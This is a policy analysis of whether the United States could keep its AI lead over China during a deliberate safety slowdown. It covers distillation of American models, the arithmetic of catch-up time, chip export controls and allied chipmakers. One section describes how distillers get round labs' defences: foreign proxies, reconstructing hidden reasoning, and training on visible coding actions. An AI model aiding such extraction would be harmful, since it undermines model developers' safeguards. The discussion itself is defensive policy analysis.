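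China has an advantage on price. In a test for Bloomberg Businessweek, published in Spanish in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), building the same online coffee shop cost $48.99 with Fable 5 and $11.91 with China's Kimi K3. It cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT 5.6 Luna, so American labs can compete on price when they choose to. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have still adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai.

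These businesses still use AI in the American economy, so their choices don't put China ahead in adoption. But they weaken the link between having the best models and earning money from them. If American labs stopped improving their products for a year, more customers might decide that a cheaper Chinese model was good enough. The labs would then have less money for chips, and compute is the American advantage that a slowdown would otherwise not affect.

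### Is this enough for Plan B?

The United States leads by an average of seven months, which is five months short of Plan B's minimum and more than two years short of its upper end. A government that kept two months in reserve would have five to spend on safety. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would raise that to seven. Epoch's index last showed a gap of more than a year in 2024, and newer figures above a year are forecasts or calculations of what the lead would be under other conditions.

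More chips alone would not easily close the gap. At a little over three months per doubling, adding five months to the lead would require almost tripling America's compute advantage over China, from 16 to 1 to about 46 to 1. Reaching a three-year lead this way would take a ratio in the thousands, far beyond what past trends can support. Reducing what China gains from American work would be faster. On IFP's figure of 13 months, the existing compute advantage might then be just enough for the one-year minimum. Anthropic claims that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable, which would fall in the lower half of Plan B's range.

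## Would Chinese labs catch up if American labs slowed down?

Opponents of a slowdown usually assume that Chinese labs would keep going at the same speed and soon take the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes the investor David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". If he is right, American labs with a seven-month lead could delay for seven months before Chinese labs caught up.

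According to the drafting argument, Chinese labs would not necessarily catch up, because they may be fast partly because American labs are. If so, they would slow down when American labs did. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares them to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The dispute is about how much of Chinese progress depends on American work, since hardly anyone thinks all of it does.

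### The channels of drafting

Distillation is the channel with the most evidence. A lab can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Distillation saves the most money on skills that were expensive to produce. American labs now teach many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. A lab that distils gets the successful attempts without paying for the failed ones. Hindustan Times reports that American firms spend more than half of their compute on techniques like reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

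In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to Fudan University (2026). By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months. Both counts are Anthropic's own, and the company wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale.

The counts also don't measure how much the copying helped. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), calls distillation the core of Chinese labs' strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what the three labs in Anthropic's February announcement used Claude for and judges the impact "very mixed", though it grants that they may also have used Claude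 for projects nobody tracked.

Chinese labs also pick up ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct other labs' methods from public information. Just knowing that a breakthrough is possible leads other labs to put serious effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed OpenAI after it released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering.

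Training data gets cheaper with time. Frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same products more widely some months later, for much less. A lab that waits can spend the savings on more training and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work.

A spy could also steal a lab's methods or model weights. If American labs stopped research but kept serving customers, Chinese labs could still distil the existing models, hire staff and steal secrets, but they would soon run out of new things to copy.

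### IFP's estimate in months

The think tank IFP estimates that distillation shortens America's lead over China by about 6.5 months. It expects America's 16-fold compute advantage to produce a 13-month lead on its own, so distillation leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the measured average of seven. On IFP's figures, each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, so distillation offsets two doublings. That is why 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

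The estimate for distillation has little evidence behind it. ChinaTalk calls that evidence useful but scarce, and gives DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model as an example. Hindustan Times describes one such experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This large gain came from DeepSeek copying its own model, whose full reasoning it could read, into a much smaller one. A Chinese model already close to the frontier might gain much less from copying an American one.

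IFP's 13-month figure depends on the compute ratio, which is disputed. With the national ratio of 9 to 1, the same rule predicts a lead of about ten months, so distillation would explain only about three months of the gap between the predicted and measured leads. With Parrack's 3.5 to 1 ratio between individual labs, the rule predicts six months, which is less than the measured lead, so there is no gap for distillation to explain. If the real lead is nine months when unreleased models are counted, as ChinaTalk estimates, distillation accounts for about four of IFP's 13 months.

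IFP's figure could also be too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, while IFP's rule gives just under 11 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months, which counts only distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington made an estimate similar to IFP's, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

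The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the constant lag of a few months as evidence for the drafting argument, arguing that it fits a cycle of copying and release better than it fits independent innovation. This is weak evidence, since two labs working independently at the same speed would also stay the same distance apart.

### How much longer the lead would last

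The arithmetic for an independent rival needs only one change to include drafting. Let a be the share of the rival's speed that is independent, and let the rest rise and fall with the leader's speed. If the leader runs at a fraction s of full speed, the rival's speed is

a + (1 − a)s.

The rival gains a(1 − s) months on the leader each month, so the two are level after

t = L / (a(1 − s)).

As before, the leader loses 1 − s months each month, so the total delay is L/a, whatever s is.

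With L = 7 and a = 0.5, the delay is 14 months. Chinese labs would catch up in 14 months if American labs paused completely, and in 28 months if American labs ran at half speed. Keeping two months of the lead in reserve would cut the delay to 10 months. Plan B's minimum delay of one year would require a to be at most 0.58 without the reserve, or 0.42 with it.

Nobody has measured *a*, the share of their speed that Chinese labs produce themselves, but two estimates imply values around one half. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that catching up would take about a year, which puts *a* between one-third and two-thirds. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab can do research 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable Chinese one. At that rate the American lead should have grown since 2024, but it has not. If drafting is the reason, *a* is about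 53%. IFP estimates how much of a gap distillation closes, which is different from how much of China's speed depends on it, so its figures don't give *a* directly.

The formula assumes that Chinese labs slow down as soon as American labs do, but they could keep learning from models already on the market. If they kept their full speed for three months and then dropped to half, they would catch up with paused American labs after 11 months instead of 14. The formula also treats *a* as constant. It might rise during a slowdown, because Chinese labs would have less left to copy as they caught up, and their own models might take over more of the research. Once Chinese labs were ahead, American labs could learn from them in turn, since Chinese companies publish most of their weights.

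Using one value of *a* for all skills is also a simplification. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs have drafted most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own over many steps. MiniMax, one of the three labs in Anthropic's February announcement, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and concentrated on this skill. ChinaTalk also thinks China is closest to the United States in coding, which matters a great deal for automating AI research.

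The lead L is uncertain. If it were 11 months, as scaling01 forecasts, instead of seven, the delay at a = 0.5 would be 22 months.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two policies open to an American government. One is to limit the labs' inputs and methods, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects that under such limits the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so labs that gave up a large share of their compute would fall back relatively little. By IFP's rule, the lead that compute alone should produce would fall from 13 months to just under ten if American labs gave up half of their compute, and to 6.5 if they gave up three-quarters.

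Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by estimating research speed. His figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American lab that halved its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed and still be about a third faster than an equally capable Chinese lab. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. The United States could also use up part of its lead first, then set its research compute at about twice China's level and pull ahead again.

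Parrack also thinks a slowdown might delay labs less than people expect. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. This is speculative, because nobody knows which setbacks a slower lab would have avoided.

These calculations apply to cuts in compute. A ban on using AI to automate research could slow American labs much more if AI systems already did most of their research and Chinese labs kept using AI for theirs.

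The other policy in ChinaTalk's comparison lets labs keep building but makes them test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose drafting is worth six months to China and American labs wait an extra six months before each release. Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. It would look smaller to the public, who would be comparing new Chinese models with older American ones.

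Release delays would do less to prevent other kinds of drafting, since departing staff and spies could still carry ideas out of the labs. Delays also wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the labs, where recursive self-improvement would happen, so ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing. A government following Plan B would have to combine release delays with limits on inputs.

### Could China make up the difference?

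Parrack compares the compute of single labs, so the argument would be weaker if China pooled several labs' compute. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab, four Chinese labs of that size would together have slightly more than the American lab. Under the square-root rule, the pooled project would be about 7% faster than the American lab at full speed. It would no longer need to draft behind the American lab, and a seven-month lead would give the United States at most about seven months to spend on safety.

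China may have too few chips for this to work. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. But these companies also use their chips to serve customers and rent many of them to others, so a single American lab may have far fewer for research. The American government could pool compute too, but that would require a much larger intervention in its own industry. China may also not want to pool its compute. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI. An American slowdown might change their minds, though, if it made them think China could take the lead.

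Chinese labs could also find their own ways to do more with less compute, and they have a good record of this. Chan describes models that use only a fraction of their parts for each piece of text, ways to handle long documents with less compute, and number formats that take up less memory. He considers the distillation campaigns serious but says they do not fully explain Chinese progress. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and calls distillation far from the primary driver of progress in China, though it accepts that training on frontier models' outputs gives a new model a good start in reasoning.

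ChinaTalk doubts that more efficient methods could make up for no longer having American labs to follow. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why labs with less compute should find better methods faster, since labs with more compute can run more experiments. American labs also adopt Chinese discoveries. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that even the most innovative Chinese labs mostly use their discoveries to build products that imitate American ones. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it took from American labs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If that is true, Kimi K3, China's best model, is poor evidence that Chinese labs can advance without American ones. Ahmed notes that several leading Chinese labs reject the claim that distillation explains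 their advances.

China's present rate of discovery is already included in *a*, so efficiency gains would change the calculation only if they came faster during a slowdown. They might, because American researchers left with little to do could move to Chinese labs, and investors could put more money into those labs. Chinese labs could also hire more people at home, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them stay there to work. A rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.7 would cut the delay from 14 months to 10.

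Chips would again limit how much Chinese labs gained from new researchers and money. Researchers need compute for their experiments, and extra money buys little compute if the best chips are hard to get. But capital is also a constraint. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American labs revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. A partial slowdown is less likely than a full pause to send researchers and revenue to Chinese labs, because American labs would still have interesting work to offer and products to sell.

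### Does any AI lead last?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri doubts that a country can keep a lead in AI at all. He argues that AI capabilities spread quickly because AI is software, and says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He opposes giving up safety rules to stay ahead, because he thinks it makes no sense to sacrifice lasting safety for an advantage that disappears within months.

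Percentages like these are weak evidence, since a two per cent gap can amount to a lead of several months. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025. But the United States has stayed ahead by producing new models as China matched the old ones, and in a slowdown it would produce them more slowly.

Abiri's argument therefore counts against both racing and any plan that needs a long lead. A government that accepted it would have little reason to save its lead for later, because the lead would vanish anyway. It would also have to finish its safety work within months, whereas Plan B calls for one to three years.

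### What if the labs stop distillation?

American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated classifiers to spot extraction attempts, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. It may lose 5 to 7% of its revenue through the new measures.

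Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three government security agencies want labs to go further. They recommend stricter identity checks, and suggest that labs vary their models' answers or quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. These measures could worsen the service for customers whom a lab wrongly suspects.

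The companies' figures measure how much data distillers get, and a 90% fall in data may not reduce what Chinese models learn by 90%. Distillers will presumably try hardest to keep getting the most useful data, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers purchases of these conversations harder to stop than direct attacks, because the original user may have been an ordinary customer.

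Hidden reasoning is also easier to replace than it sounds. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when they trained on this reasoning. In coding, labs can't hide everything, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer reveals each action it takes. Chinese labs can train on these actions, check the code by running it, and then use reinforcement learning to improve further. The defences may therefore work worst for coding, the skill that matters most for AI research.

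By late November 2026, DeepSeek was struggling with the defences, according to Ahmed. But Washington had also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. If the gap widens to the nine months he warns of, the change will not show which measure caused it.

If the defences work, American labs can no longer slow China down by slowing themselves, because Chinese labs are no longer drafting. But a slowdown might use up less of the American lead. Suppose the defences ended all drafting and Chinese labs could manage half the American speed by themselves. American labs could then run at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their seven-month lead, or pause completely for 14 months before Chinese labs caught up. If they first spent six months at full speed, the lead would grow to ten months and allow a 20-month pause, although the models would also be more dangerous by then.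 IFP's figures are less favourable, since they imply that the lead would stop growing at about 13 months.

But Chinese labs might not stay at half speed. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven, he thinks copying Claude can keep narrowing the gap but will hardly ever let ByteDance get ahead. If American defences pushed other Chinese labs to stop distilling too, they would probably fall behind at first and then get better at original research. If they reached 90% of American speed, they would catch up with paused American labs in under eight months, and they would already have practice working without a leader to follow.

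## Can chip export controls and allied chipmaking states preserve the lead?

If Chinese labs had no American work to copy, their progress would depend even more on how many chips they could get. The American government limits that number through export controls, which are rules on what companies may sell abroad and to whom. The controls work because a handful of companies perform the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Most of these companies are in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, so those governments would have to keep restricting sales to China throughout a slowdown of several years.

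### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which shine patterned light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML also makes most of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, competing with Nikon and Canon in Japan. Chip factories buy their other tools from companies such as Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive coating.

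An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid leaving the processor idle. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, and a company such as Supermicro builds the result into servers for data centres.

China lacks EUV machines because the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling them there since 2019. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), the Dutch extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, therefore makes AI processors for Huawei with older machines, which have to expose each layer several times, and small errors add up. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many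 wafers for the same number of chips. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese manufacturers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

American export law can apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can require a licence for a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose key equipment was built with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so Washington can forbid TSMC from making certain chips for Chinese customers. Trump first used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and the Commerce Department has since extended it to chipmaking equipment. A law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the version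 for advanced chips still applies worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, also requires factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is for a data centre. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption.

US export law has gaps that only allied governments can fill. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse on X that favours leaving these matters to Trump, describes one from his first term. A Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but it contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale. American officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, the Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2024, after the Netherlands updated its own rules, licensing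 for two ASML models passed from American to Dutch officials, whose licences Washington cannot cancel.

Repairs and inspections depend on allies too. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, which the manufacturer's engineers provide on site. Washington can threaten to cut a company off from American parts if it services a restricted factory, but the company's own government can forbid the work directly. Chips can also disappear after a legal sale to a third country, where only the local authorities can routinely inspect warehouses and data centres. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

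### Chip sales and smuggling

American policy has swung back and forth since the first controls on AI chips in 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set a month later, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country, and a cap on Chinese shipments at half of what American customers received. The cap was loose, since it would have let Chinese buyers take a third of the two countries' combined supply. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster.

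Beijing turned out to be a greater obstacle to these sales than Washington. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government restricted imports to encourage the companies to use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping these chips but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

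Smugglers have moved chips on a similar scale. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese developers' published weights. The patterns suggest that the developers trained leading models on Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200 and which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and some of the labs may have rented them abroad.

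### Renting compute abroad

Until November 2026, renting computing power abroad was the easiest way around the controls. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the world's largest importers of AI chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in such data centres.

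Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

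The rule also covers chips already in data centres. An operator that later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit needs permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exporters are supposed to check who owns a data centre's customers and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. A Chinese lab could still try to rent through an intermediary, or in small amounts from many unconnected operators. It might also claim to be running a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, because the rule exempts these.

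The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS now says the 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals, but it used to advise that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. If a court struck the rule down during a slowdown, Chinese labs could regain a large amount of compute within weeks.

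Congress may tighten the export controls. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable. The MATCH Act would extend the controls on chipmaking tools. Congress had stalled on such bills for more than a year until a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese agent, so political support may be less stable than the sudden agreement suggests.

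### How much compute do the controls keep from China?

The size of the rental market gives an indication of how many chips China would have without the controls, which nobody can observe. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the October quarter's pace, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have been less than $10 billion a year. The rule may therefore matter several times as much as whether the H200 is banned or approved, although part of the forecast loss could come from other customers in the five newly restricted countries. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

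China's own factories could replace only a small part of this. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall this much even if Huawei's output stayed level, because Nvidia's could double. China also has other chip designers, and actual production may differ from company plans. But even if China's total output were several times Huawei's, it would be far below Nvidia's.

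Chipmaking tools will determine how quickly this changes. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese factories, over twice as many as in late 2023. The Vietnamese news site VietTimes reports in *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* that China can make only about five such machines a year, a rate at which replacing its imported machines would take almost 70 years. This is why supporters of the MATCH Act wanted to stop repairs as well as sales. VietTimes reports that repeated exposures wear the machines out faster, and that production lines could shut down one after another without foreign maintenance. The latest version of the bill allows toolmakers to continue repairs with American permission, so its effect will depend on how freely Washington grants it.

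### Anthropic's claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, Chinese labs' rental of compute abroad and the distillation of American models, and tighten controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the advantage to grow, because more compute leads to better methods and better models help build their successors. It adds that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, so chip controls would also limit distillation.

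Anthropic bases the range on a scenario and does not derive it from data, though it cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. IFP estimates that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, so an 11-fold advantage would produce a lead of about 11 months once distillation ended. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of more than 160 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's more generous estimate, that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, gives almost exactly Anthropic's range. The lower end therefore looks possible if the controls work nearly perfectly, but the upper end would require compute to matter much more than IFP estimates.

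Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. These policies would hold back competitors that offer cheaper models and leave more of the scarce chip supply for American buyers, including Anthropic. That is a reason to look for independent estimates, but the company's argument could still be right.

A second difficulty is that American labs keep working at full speed in Anthropic's favourable scenario, so the lead would not grow as described if a government started spending it in 2027. A government that waited until 2028 might have a year or more to spend, but takeoff could come first. Kokotajlo's median date for takeoff is the end of 2028.

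### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics think the controls slow China now but will leave it with a stronger chip industry later. Bernstein estimates that local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. VietTimes reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass-producing an advanced generation of ordinary memory in September 2026 without EUV machines. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers.

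Hindustan Times opposes the MATCH Act on similar grounds, since toolmakers use their Chinese revenue to pay for the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. It quotes a pseudonymous lithography expert who thinks that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. Aishengna could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. The softer repair rules reduce this danger but also make it easier for Chinese factories to keep running.

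Anthropic replies that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls. Beijing also restricted imports of the H200, an American chip it could have had, which suggests that selling it more American chips would not have ended its drive for self-sufficiency. Still, years of unpredictable American rules may be one reason Beijing would rather not depend on imports.

How much this matters for Plan B depends on timing. If takeoff comes around 2028 and the slowdown lasts one to three years, a Chinese industry that matures in the late 2030s would come too late to count against controls today. Marsh accepts that chip controls are probably useful for Plan B if AGI arrives soon. He finds controls on chipmaking tools somewhat more promising because they directly delay Chinese self-sufficiency, but he thinks the boost to China's toolmakers might outweigh that delay in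 the long run. If AGI takes another fifteen years, the critics have the better case, because the controls might stop being effective just when a government needed them.

### What the allies gain and lose

The costs and benefits differ considerably from one ally to another.

| Ally | What its companies provide | Possible gain from controls | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Slower growth of Chinese toolmakers, if they cannot learn from ASML's machines | Much of ASML's Chinese business, 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 |
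| Japan | Other chipmaking tools, DUV machines, light-sensitive coatings | Slower growth of Chinese toolmakers | Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Less competition for Samsung and SK hynix if Chinese memory makers stall | Sales to China, and possible retaliation against Korean factories there |
| Taiwan | Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC stays further ahead of SMIC | Orders from Chinese chip designers |

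The Netherlands objects most strongly. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. In *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, Quell (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament the restrictions go "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China. The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop the bill.

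The dispute is partly about who decides on allied controls. Under current American law, the president is to seek matching controls from allies "to the extent possible". The MATCH Act would give allies about eight months to adopt rules with the same practical effect as the American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict their companies directly, through rules that apply outside the United States. This might produce tighter controls within a year, but it would also give allied voters the impression that their governments had no choice. A later Dutch government might then find it popular to withdraw from the controls.

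People outside the chip industry would probably pay too, through higher prices worldwide. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and household electronics, and it could not expand this production without new DUV machines.

### What pressure can China apply?

China dominates the supply of several minerals needed to make electronics and weapons. It has imposed controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and precision equipment, and banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in November 2026 that both measures were suspended, so Beijing could threaten to bring them back without designing new ones. The Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the November rule but did not specify them.

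Beijing can also reward or punish companies through its market. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, when they were buying as many machines as they could. Sales that large give an allied government a reason to relax its export rules. But using such pressure also hurts China. If it shuts out ASML, its chipmakers lose machines they cannot yet replace, and a long mineral ban encourages other countries to open their own mines.

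The American government may be the easiest party to persuade to relax the chip controls. In 2025 Trump agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that would have extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists an unfinished tariff deal and the new chip curbs among the strains on relations after his November summit with Xi Jinping. A president who wants a trade deal could offer to relax the controls, even during a slowdown that depends on them.

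### If one ally left during a slowdown

The damage would depend on which ally left and how early. Taiwan's departure would help China fastest, because TSMC already has working factories that could make Chinese designs. It is also the least likely departure, because TSMC depends heavily on American tools and customers, and Taiwan on American military support. If South Korea resumed sales of high-bandwidth memory, it would relieve a shortage that limits how many AI processors China can finish. Dutch machines would take longer to have an effect, since factories must install and adjust them before making chips. But a few years would be enough, since China more than doubled its stock of DUV machines in less than three years. EUV machines would be the most serious loss over a long slowdown, because they would let SMIC make smaller circuits again.

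If an ally's departure doubled China's compute, the lead that America's compute supports would shrink by a little over three months under IFP's rule. That would leave less than two of the five months that a government could spend after keeping its reserve. Winning the ally back wouldn't undo the loss, because China would keep the chips and machines it had already bought. The other allies would also lose by keeping their controls. Once ASML was selling freely, for example, Japan would gain little by stopping Nikon and Canon from doing the same.

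Washington could retaliate by cutting the ally's companies off from American parts and software, but American labs depend on the same companies. If ASML could not maintain TSMC's machines, Nvidia would soon have fewer chips to sell in the United States. Small threats, such as fines or limits on particular products, are the most believable.

### Would allies keep paying while American labs hold back?

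Until now, the main argument for the controls has been that they keep democracies ahead in AI. During a slowdown, allied companies would give up sales to China while American labs deliberately let the gap shrink. Allies would still benefit, since an AI that escaped human control would endanger the Dutch as much as the Americans. However, each ally would get this benefit whether or not its own companies gave up sales, which is a reason to leave that to other countries.

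Allies' willingness to accept a slowdown would depend partly on its form. Nvidia says its backlog of orders is so large that the November rule will not reduce its overall revenue. Its suppliers can bear the loss of Chinese customers as long as others will buy every chip. If American labs stopped buying chips for a year, TSMC, ASML and SK hynix would lose American orders on top of the Chinese ones. A cap on research compute that moved chips to safety work and paying customers would preserve most of the American orders, so allies would find it much easier to accept.

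The United States' recent record makes it harder to ask allies for patience. In 2026 it arranged to collect a tariff on H200 chips bound for China, while Congress was preparing to make the Dutch stop selling much older technology to China. Allies would have more reason to keep cooperating if the United States shared the results of its safety research, compensated their companies for lost sales, or gave them a say in when the slowdown began and ended. It would need to agree on these terms beforehand, because an ally could demand far more once the slowdown had started.

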